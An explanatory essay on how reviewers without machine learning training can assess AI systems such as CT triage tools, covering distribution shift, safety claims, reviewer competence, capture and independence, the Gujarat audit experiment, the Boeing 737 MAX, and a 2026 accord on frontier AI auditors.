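# How non-specialist reviewers can competently assess machine learning systems they did not build

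## What the reviewer is asked to judge, and why machine learning makes it harder

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Hospitals, aircraft makers and employers have begun to use such systems for work in which a mistake can injure a person or cost them a job. Before a system is used, someone who did not build it usually has to judge whether it is safe enough. This reviewer may be an official at a regulator, an engineer at a certification company or a doctor on a hospital committee. Many reviewers are non-specialists, meaning that they are experts in safety engineering, medicine or audit but have no training in building machine learning systems. Most of their evidence comes from the developer, the organisation that built the system.

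### A tool that flags urgent scans

When CT scans arrive faster than a hospital's radiologists can read them, a scan that shows bleeding in the brain may wait behind twenty routine ones. A triage tool processes each scan as it arrives and, if it detects signs of an emergency, moves the scan up the queue or alerts a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first classified such a tool in February 2018 and then wrote the category into federal regulations (FDA, 2020). The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* allows the software to prioritise scans and send notifications, but not to pass on anything else from its analysis of the image. Even with this limit, the tools can save a lot of time. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to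 19.

A typical tool contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. To train it, the developer collects past scans that radiologists have labelled as showing a bleed or not. A training program runs a scan through the network, compares the resulting score with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody writes down what a bleed looks like. When the scores are good enough, the developer freezes the parameters and picks a threshold, and the tool then flags any scan that scores above it.

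Good scores on the training scans prove little, because a large network can nearly memorise them. Developers therefore keep some scans out of training, as a test set, and use them to estimate how the tool will do on new patients. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data is used to fit the model's parameters, validation data to tune the choices around them, such as how long to train, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on sale.

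The test usually measures sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, pooled the published studies and estimated that commercial tools have about 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 100 of 1,000 scans showed bleeds, a tool with those rates would flag 90 of them, miss 10, and raise about 45 false alarms among the other 900.

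### When the scans change

A test result holds for scans like the ones in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer trained or tested a system on and the data it is used on. Patients may differ between hospitals, which *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* calls population shift, or the disease may be more or less common, which it calls prevalence shift. The scanners may differ too. An older review of 86 radiology algorithms, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that 81% of them were less accurate on data from elsewhere. Alhasan and colleagues report newer, milder figures for brain bleeds, with sensitivity 7 to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data.

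Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, isolated the effect by scanning the same realistic model of a human head 126 times. The model contained three aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). They varied the radiation dose over 21 levels and used two methods of turning the raw signal into an image. A commercial flagging tool marked one aneurysm in 117 of the scans, another in 94 and the smallest in 3. In nine scans it marked nothing. Five neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms in the same images at every dose above 2 milligray, a very low setting.

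With one of the imaging methods, the tool also became erratic at some of the higher doses, where a radiologist would expect a better picture. The experiment is good evidence that a change of settings that makes little difference to a radiologist can alter the tool's output. It is weak evidence of how the tool performs on the larger aneurysms covered by its American clearance, because the aneurysms tested measured 2 to 4 millimetres and the FDA cleared the tool only for those above 5. The hospital was using it under European approval, which set no size limit.

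In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial breast-screening system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms, using the same threshold for every machine. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, was 90.5% on images from both Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on images from Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%, but radiologists reading images from the same machines had caught 94%. Setting a separate threshold for the Philips machines raised the system's sensitivity on their images to 77%.

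The other case is a London trial of Google's system, which ran without affecting anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold for calling women back was set on images from 2016, and the system was switched on in 2023. At one screening service it would have called back 11.3% of women for further checks, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. Yet a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the system scores a breast with cancer above one without, stayed at 0.98. The system still ranked cases well, but the threshold was wrong, and a reviewer who looked only at the 0.98 would have missed this.

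### Why reading the code does not help

A reviewer of conventional software can also check the code against its requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how aviation engineers do this systematically for predictable code with defined requirements, under a standard called DO-178. The core of the method is tracing in both directions. Suppose a requirement reads "if the scan file has no patient number, show a warning". The reviewer can trace it to a piece of the design, then to certain lines of code, then to a test that runs those lines. The reviewer can also trace code back to the requirements, and any code that meets no requirement needs an explanation. This is laborious, but a careful outsider can do much of it and can see where a link is missing.

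In a neural network, no lines of code correspond to a requirement such as "flag scans that show a bleed". The program contains instructions for multiplying and adding, which would be the same if the network sorted photographs of dogs, and millions of parameters, none of which represents the requirement. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the requirement can't be traced to code because the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the resulting parameters. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly wrote in a research plan that current practice relies on low-level tracing and repeatable tests, which is not feasible for many AI technologies.

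*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also blames unpredictable output, which seems the lesser problem for a scan tool. A frozen network will normally give the same score for the same file. But two scans of one patient never produce quite the same file. At several dose levels, Goelz and colleagues got different answers from three scans of their model head with identical settings.

The remaining evidence is statistical. The reviewer learns how often the tool was right on a sample of scans and has to decide how far that accuracy will hold for scans the tool has not been tested on.

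### Claims, safety cases and three kinds of reviewer

That decision needs to be about a specific safety claim, which is a statement that a named system, used in stated conditions, will keep a stated harm within a stated limit. The hospital might claim that version 3 of the tool, on head CT scans of adults from its two scanners, will leave no more than 10 in every 100 bleeds unflagged. "The tool is 90% accurate" is not a safety claim, because it names no conditions and no harm.

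A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For the hospital, the test results are evidence, and the argument must justify applying results from other hospitals' scanners to its own two. Lee and colleagues warn that safety cases were developed for systems with precise specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers often discover what a trained model can do only after training it. The warning applies most strongly to general-purpose chatbots and agents. A scan tool with one job and frozen parameters is closer to those earlier systems, though it also lacks the link between requirement and code.

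Who examines the case, and with what powers, varies a good deal.

Regulators have legal powers both before and after a system is sold. In the United States, a triage tool needs FDA review before sale, and the FDA can delay or refuse clearance. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires the test methods, the characteristics of the data set, accuracy figures with their statistical uncertainty, and results broken down by factors that include imaging equipment. The breakdown by equipment would expose a problem like the one with the Philips machines. For action after sale, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the powers of the European Commission's AI Office over the systems it supervises. The office can request information, inspect premises, impose fines, withdraw a system (stop further supply) or recall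 it (take it back or disable it where it is already in use).

Outside certifiers and auditors are usually private organisations. In Europe their main legal role is in conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out these assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can demand the training, validation and testing data, ask for more evidence or tests, and run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can request access to the trained model only after every other reasonable means has failed, and it must give reasons for the request. If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer has to retrain the system before applying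 again.

Several of these powers will also extend to products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in such products, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. An auditor whom a company hires outside any such procedure has only the rights set out in the contract.

The internal reviewer works for the developer or for the organisation that will use the system. For some uses, nobody else reviews the system before it is sold. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that high-risk systems in education, employment and law enforcement go through "internal control", without a notified body. An internal reviewer at a developer may see far more than any outsider and can delay a launch for as long as management allows. A hospital's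 own reviewer can advise against buying the tool, or insist on first testing it on the hospital's scans, but cannot compel the developer to disclose more than the purchase contract provides for.

### Knowing less, and depending on the developer

All three face the same difficulty to different degrees. The reviewer knows less about the system than the party under review and depends on that party for evidence. Hiring a machine learning expert helps with the lack of knowledge, though the reviewer must then choose between experts who disagree. But even the best expert cannot examine data that the developer has not handed over.

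The scan studies show how much this matters. Goelz and colleagues could run the tool but could not see how it worked, and without details of its training data they could only suggest that it had been trained on too few images at unusual doses. A company executive told Blum and colleagues that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Philips is not on that list, which would explain the poor result, but nobody outside the company can check the executive's account.

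Still, both teams found the weakness without inspecting the model's internals. They had the product, suitable scans and enough knowledge of radiology to guess what might make it fail. A non-specialist with the same things can look for weaknesses this way, even without a code trail to follow.

### Three questions that reviews confuse

"Is it safe?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

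One question is whether the developer followed the required process. This includes whether it documented its data, kept the test set apart, recorded its changes and had somebody check them. Annex VII covers this in an examination of the developer's quality management system, which is separate from the examination of the product's technical file. A reviewer with a background in audit can do much of this alone. But a developer can follow every procedure and still produce a tool that fails on one make of scanner.

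Judging whether the product performs requires measuring it under the conditions in the claim. Non-specialists are most likely to need help with this, because errors in the choice of scans, the threshold and the statistics are hard to spot. The London trial shows that even a correct measurement can be the wrong one to rely on.

The reviewer must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which no test result can settle. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but this definition doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Suppose the tool does miss 10 bleeds in 100. If radiologists read every unflagged scan within the hour, as they did before, those ten patients lose little and the other ninety gain. If the hospital starts leaving unflagged scans until morning, the same ten misses may be intolerable, even though the software and its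 sensitivity are the same. Judging whether the risk is acceptable therefore requires knowledge of emergency medicine and of how the night shift works, and a machine learning engineer has no special authority on either.

Reviews go wrong when an answer to one of these questions passes for an answer to another, as when a certificate for good process gets read as proof of performance, or a high accuracy figure as permission to proceed. Keeping them apart is easier if the reviewer takes the work in order, going back a step whenever a later one turns up a problem:

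1. Decide what the reviewers must know, and assemble a team that knows it.
2. Secure the team's independence from the developer.
3. Fix the safety claim in exact words and test the argument for it.
4. Check the test results and the data behind them.
5. Where the team cannot judge for itself, decide which experts and which AI tools to believe.
6. Reach a verdict on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

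## Deciding what the reviewers must know and assembling the team

Answering the three questions in a review requires knowledge of audit, statistics, radiology and how the night shift works, plus some familiarity with machine learning. Hardly anyone knows all of this, so a hospital needs a team. It is less obvious how much each member must understand of what the others know.

### Doing a specialism and talking about it

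The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish two ways of knowing a specialism. People with contributory expertise can do the work, such as running the experiment or training the network. People with only interactional expertise cannot do the work, but they can discuss it fluently with those who can, because they have spent a long time talking with them. Collins and Evans argue that such people can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, and they think peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise.

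Part of their evidence is a test that Collins took himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. The test was an imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes how a real expert questions a group that includes the sociologist. The sociologist passes if the judges can't tell from the answers who the outsider is.

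Collins passed after nearly a decade of immersion, under rules that helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal (such as who had supervised his doctorate) and edited the answers to hide differences of style. Most of these rules were fair, since the aim was to test his grasp of the physics, but the ban on mathematics matters more for reviewers. Somebody reviewing a scan tool has to decide whether 35 cancers are enough to support a sensitivity figure, and that requires a calculation, however fluently they can discuss the subject.

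An argument Collins had in 2000 shows how fluency can help someone question an expert's claim. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, was planning detectors 4 kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype already had low enough noise, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether power recycling could add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, though he considered this a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

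Collins needed no mathematics to notice that the test and the claim were about machines in different configurations. A hospital reviewer should likewise ask which scanners, radiation doses and imaging methods the developer tested a scan tool with, and which ones the hospital uses. But Collins knew to ask about power recycling because he had listened to physicists for years. In a hospital, the person who knows which scanner settings matter is probably a radiographer or a medical physicist, so the chair should make sure the team includes one.

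Collins and Evans also warn that a clear account of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they don't. A developer's well-written summary could easily have this effect on a committee. Even real fluency has limits. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

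Nobody knows how fluent a person can become through talk alone. Collins and Evans offer the bold conjecture that full fluency is possible, though they did not really believe it when they set out in 2007 to find where it fails. They tested blind people, who have never shared the practices of the sighted, and were surprised not to find the limit. However, a hospital committee has perhaps a few weeks to learn this way, compared with the lifetime that blind people have spent among the sighted.

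The committee doesn't need to pass for engineers. Collins and Evans suggest that people who would fail the imitation game should ask which questions they could not answer, and whether those gaps are serious enough to undermine what they want to claim. Asking the same questions is a sensible way for the committee to plan its review.

### What judges understood about science

American trial judges have faced a similar task for decades. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. It suggested they consider whether a test could show the theory to be false (falsifiability), how often the method gives a wrong answer, whether the work has been peer reviewed, and whether the field generally accepts it. Many state courts adopted the same approach.

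*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative random sample of 400 state judges. In structured telephone interviews, the judges said what they thought of the criteria, what the criteria meant and how they would apply them. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and a similar share did so for error rates. The judges did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which a person can check without knowing any science. This may partly explain why general acceptance, the older legal test, still tended to decide the matter in published rulings of that period.

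Judges have long practice in weighing testimony, but having the right list of questions did not enable them to understand the answers. A hospital committee with "check the error rate" on its form could be in the same position. The survey is 25 years old, however, and it asked judges to define falsifiability over the telephone, which is hard to do. A judge who defined it badly might still handle real evidence sensibly.

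In a more recent survey of judges by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, those who reported more extensive training also reported excluding a larger share of forensic evidence (CSAFE, 2025). This is only mildly encouraging evidence that training helps, because the figures come from the judges themselves, sceptical judges may seek out more training, and a judge who excludes more evidence is not necessarily excluding the right evidence. On average, the judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, although by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. A developer's engineers may be similarly overconfident when they tell reviewers how rarely their tool goes wrong.

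The safest lesson is that training should end with a task, which can be quite simple, rather than a certificate of attendance. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, Dan Howl of BCS, the chartered institute for IT, gives basic statistics and Bayesian probability as examples of the knowledge the work relies on. Bayesian probability deals with how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate of how likely something is. A trainer could test it by asking how many of the scan tool's flags are correct if the tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

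The answer depends on how common bleeds are. With 100 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, the tool correctly flags 90 and raises 45 false alarms, so two flags in three are correct. At a hospital with 20 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, it correctly flags 18 and raises 49 false alarms, so only about one flag in four is correct. A team member who can explain why the same tool does so much worse on this measure at the second hospital should be able to follow a statistician's argument. Anyone who can't needs more practice before the review starts.

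### What the rules require of an organisation, a team and a person

European law places most of its requirements on the reviewing organisation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, a notified body must have competence "in the specific field" and enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. These staff must have experience with the relevant types of AI system, data and computing.

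The European Union tied this competence to particular technologies in its amendments of July 2026. A body that applies to assess AI systems must now select codes from a list to show which kinds it can assess. There are separate codes for systems that process images and video, systems that process text, and generative AI, so a body designated only for chatbots could not certify a scan tool. But the codes are broad, and the image code covers both brain scans and factory cameras. Another set of codes identifies the product law involved, which narrows the field to medical devices, but no code shows that anyone on the staff has worked with head CTs.

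Somebody also has to check the body's competence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires a national authority to include an attestation of competence when it puts a body forward. Jacobs and colleagues, of the German accreditation body, say the preferred proof is accreditation, in which a national body assesses the certifier against an international standard. For the Annex VII procedure, European accreditors favour the standard for certifying products over the one for auditing management systems, because the assessor must also examine the product's technical documentation. For some other products, such as certain boats and radio equipment, the law allows an audit of the manufacturer's quality system instead, but the accreditors still expect the auditors to know enough about the product to make professional judgements. If doubts about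 a body arise later, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies* requires the Commission to investigate where necessary.

For now, bodies that already certify medical devices may assess the AI in them before obtaining a designation under the AI Act, provided that their existing notification included a check against Article 31's main rules on competence and independence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. A hospital that relies on a certificate from one of these bodies should ask what the earlier check covered, since a body with expertise in hip implants may know very little about neural networks.

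Regulators face a similar requirement. Article 70 of the AI Act obliges national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and the risks to health and safety. The 2026 amendments did not change this duty, but they give the Commission's AI Office a weaker guarantee. The binding text provides for "adequate resources", while the call for permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise appears only in the preamble. Agencies can also lose staff, as the FDA lost some of its device reviewers in the 2025 cuts.

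ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures by which a company governs its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for such certifiers, which requires a firm to set competence criteria for its auditors and evaluate them. ISO/IEC 42006 may well produce better auditors of these policies and procedures, which are all that the certificate covers.

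The Act's most useful rule for teams is Article 31's requirement that a notified body keep enough competence in-house to evaluate any work it outsources. This comes close to a legal requirement for interactional expertise. The body can hire a statistician for a month, but someone on its own staff must be able to judge the statistician's work.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives some idea of the mix of skills a team needs. It reports research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which found that all AI auditors needed to know about risks and ways to reduce them, the relevant rules and the sector where the system would be used. Those who audit a company's governance relied more on leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology needed deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Few people would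 have both sets of skills, and the roadmap notes that assurance firms already struggle to recruit people with the full range.

Requirements for individuals are the least detailed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has published guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning. This *Concept Paper* lists topics that everyone involved should learn about, including the basic concepts of AI, human factors, safety management and information security. It recommends awareness training for all staff, up to top management, and changes to the licences of people who will operate the systems. For regulators and inspectors, it recommends only the awareness training, with no set level to reach. Pilots have to pass examinations for their licences, so if EASA's rules follow this guidance, the pilot who uses a system may face a stricter check than the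 inspector who approves it.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA acknowledges that its staff, unlike those in industry, do not take part in developing AI, and that the resulting knowledge gap could harm its core safety work. It plans to train them and expose them to real projects as early as possible, partly through "innovation partnership contracts" with companies. This is the kind of immersion that worked for Collins, and it probably teaches more than a slide presentation would. It also means that staff will learn about AI from companies whose products the agency has to judge.

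Hospitals get little help from the law in deciding what reviewers must know. The AI Act used to require organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, these organisations need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The UK is trying to build a profession around AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems deserve trust. About 12,500 people there already work in the field, but according to the government's roadmap, nobody is sure what combination of skills they need. The government found the quality of existing certificates difficult to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. Firms mostly train their own auditors because useful courses are scarce and expensive.

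The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying people, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because the other two depend on technical standards that are still few and changing. In June 2026 it launched a consortium under BCS to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The industry association techUK, a consortium member, confirmed at the launch that the field had no agreed competency framework. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the framework as a task for the first year, which would mean by mid-2027, and gives AI auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification.

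### Testing competence and counting credentials

A reviewer can satisfy most of these requirements without showing that they can find a fault in a machine learning system. EASA's guidance covers the training delivered, and Article 31 covers experience and knowledge, which a body can document with CVs. Accreditation comes closer to a test, because the accreditor examines how the certifier works and usually watches some of its assessors on the job. But accreditation applies to the organisation, and the person who examines the scan tool may not be one of those the accreditor watched. The UK may eventually test individuals through professional registration, which, as described in its roadmap, would assess a person's skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard.

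It is also unclear how much this improves reviews. Article 31, EASA's competence provisions and the UK roadmap set out what reviewers should have but offer no evidence that reviewers who have it catch more faults, though such reviewers may well do so. A fairly easy way to find out would be to give the same flawed file to reviewers with and without a qualification and count the flaws each group finds.

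A hospital can try a small version of this on job candidates. It could give them the figures from the London breast-screening trial, including the 0.98 for accuracy, and ask what is wrong. A competent statistician should soon point to the threshold. The hospital should not hire someone who simply accepts the 0.98 as a good result, even if they have relevant certificates.

### A competence matrix for the scan tool

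Suppose the hospital is about to review its triage tool against the claim that it will miss no more than 10 in every 100 bleeds. The chair of the review is the head of patient safety, an experienced auditor with no training in machine learning. Before asking the developer for any files, the chair draws up a competence matrix, a table of what the team must be able to judge and who can judge it.

| What the team must judge | Who covers it in the hospital | What the hospital buys in | If nobody can judge it |
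|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer kept proper records and kept test scans out of training | The chair | Nothing | Treat the developer's procedures as unproven |
| Whether the hospital's scanners and settings match those in the developer's tests | A medical physicist and a CT radiographer | Nothing | Assume that they do not match |
| What each scan in a local test really shows | Two neuroradiologists, reading separately | A third, to settle disagreements | Postpone the local test |
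| Whether the test results support the claim | The chair can follow the reasoning but not check it | A statistician with experience of diagnostic tests | Stop the review |
| How the training or the threshold could have gone wrong | The chair can follow an explanation | A machine learning engineer, for a few days | Continue, and rely more on the local test |
| What a missed bleed or a false alarm leads to on each shift | An emergency doctor and a night-shift radiologist | Nothing | Give no verdict on the risk |

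The chair should enter names rather than job titles or departments, because a task assigned to "radiology" can end up with nobody doing it. The chair should also ask each person for an example of having done the task before.

A hospital that treats brain bleeds already has the clinicians it needs, so the review is most likely to be stopped by the lack of a statistician. Suppose the hospital runs the tool on past scans with 50 known bleeds and it flags 46, a miss rate of 8%. With so few bleeds, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, so the test has not shown that the tool meets the claimed limit of 10%. A statistician would point this out, but nobody else on the team is likely to notice, and the chair might well conclude that the tool meets the claim.

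The team could still finish the parts it understands, such as the audit of the developer's records and the discussion of the night shift. It should stop anyway, because the managers would probably take a thick report with six signatures as approval of the tool. Until the hospital finds a statistician, perhaps by borrowing one from a university, the honest course is to tell the managers that the review has not begun to answer whether the tool works. The developer may offer to lend one of its own statisticians, but the developer would then still be interpreting its own results.

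Not having a machine learning engineer matters less for a tool like this. The teams that tested the aneurysm detector and the breast-screening system found weaknesses in both without examining their inner workings. An engineer would mainly help the hospital decide what to test. For example, if the tool shrinks each image before processing it, the smallest bleeds may disappear, so the local test should include plenty of them. An engineer would matter much more for a general-purpose chatbot, because the range of possible inputs is so wide that a team without an engineer would hardly know what to test.

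## Keeping the review independent of the developer

If a developer offers to lend the hospital a statistician, the developer will still pay that person's salary and decide on their next promotion. This creates a risk of capture, in which a reviewer's judgement bends towards the interests of the party under review. Capture can happen even if the developer means well and the statistician is excellent. A reviewer who takes no bribe and gives an honest opinion at every step can still reach the verdict that suits the developer.

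### How capture happens

Payment is the most familiar way for a developer to influence a review. A reviewer paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy, because there will be another system to review next year. The effect is usually small and easy to miss. For example, the reviewer may move an awkward finding from the summary to an appendix, or skip some of the work because the fee is too low to cover it.

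A developer that chooses its own reviewer can weaken the review's independence even when somebody else pays. It can pick the most lenient of several firms. A reputation for leniency then brings firms business, and strict firms lose work even if nobody pressures them. A hospital has reason to be wary if the developer supplied the shortlist or changed reviewers after a bad report.

The developer may also control what the reviewer sees and can publish. It can answer a request for data with only a summary, or make the reviewer sign a confidentiality agreement that covers the findings. A reviewer who hopes for access to the next system may soften the report without being asked.

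Career ties also weaken a reviewer's independence, but more slowly. Many of the people who understand machine learning well enough to review it have worked for a developer or would like to. On the hospital's team, a neuroradiologist might be running a study funded by the developer, or hoping to join the next one.

Coming to share the developer's outlook is the hardest loss of independence to detect, because there is no payment or job offer to declare. Reviewers who spend months with a company's engineers tend to adopt their view of which problems are serious. The hospital can't simply avoid this immersion, because reviewers may need it to learn the field, as Collins did to become fluent in physics. One sign of a shared outlook is that a reviewer explains away a fault before the developer has said anything about it.

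### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment and selection comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant.

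Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's cooperation. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
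- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen, and the colleges were not competing for the same audits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

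The team also ran surprise back-checks at some of the plants under the old system to test the auditors' reports. In 29% of cases, an auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. The figures for airborne particles were worse. Auditors put 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit.

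Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

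In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, so better auditors do not explain the result. Changing the incentives was enough to make the same firms in Gujarat much more truthful, even though earlier psychological research, which the team cites, suggested that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

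The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the treated group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks still allows side payments, and back-checks without random assignment still give auditors a reason to seem lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

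How well the design would work for machine learning depends on whether a second team can repeat the measurement. For a scan tool, the hospital can ask different radiologists to reread a random fifth of the test scans. Back-checks would help much less with a claim about the chance that a chatbot will contribute to a catastrophe, because nobody can take a second measurement of that chance.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

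Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did not use machine learning. It followed fixed rules that engineers had written and reviewers could have traced. The failure lay largely in how the FAA and Boeing had organised the review.

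The FAA has long delegated parts of certification to manufacturers' own staff. At Boeing, a unit of roughly 1,500 people did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The unit's members acted for the regulator, but Boeing selected, paid and promoted them. The US transport department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly 90% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to this unit.

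The US House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes what some of these representatives knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a much faster response. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the representatives agreed.

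Boeing had a lot of money at stake because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of its representatives reported perceiving undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also collected cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, so the problem extended beyond Boeing's own employees.

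The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. During development, Boeing had let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

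Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new representative at makers of large aircraft and assign each one an FAA adviser. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

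The Act did not abolish delegation, and Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but it thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. The law strengthened supervision but, unlike the changes in Gujarat, left payment and selection mostly unchanged.

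### Auditors for frontier AI

The companies that make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's factories did. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers the accord says a company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

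The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, on 31 January. A company may therefore hire its auditor before it has settled the standards the auditor will check, and it will write those standards itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

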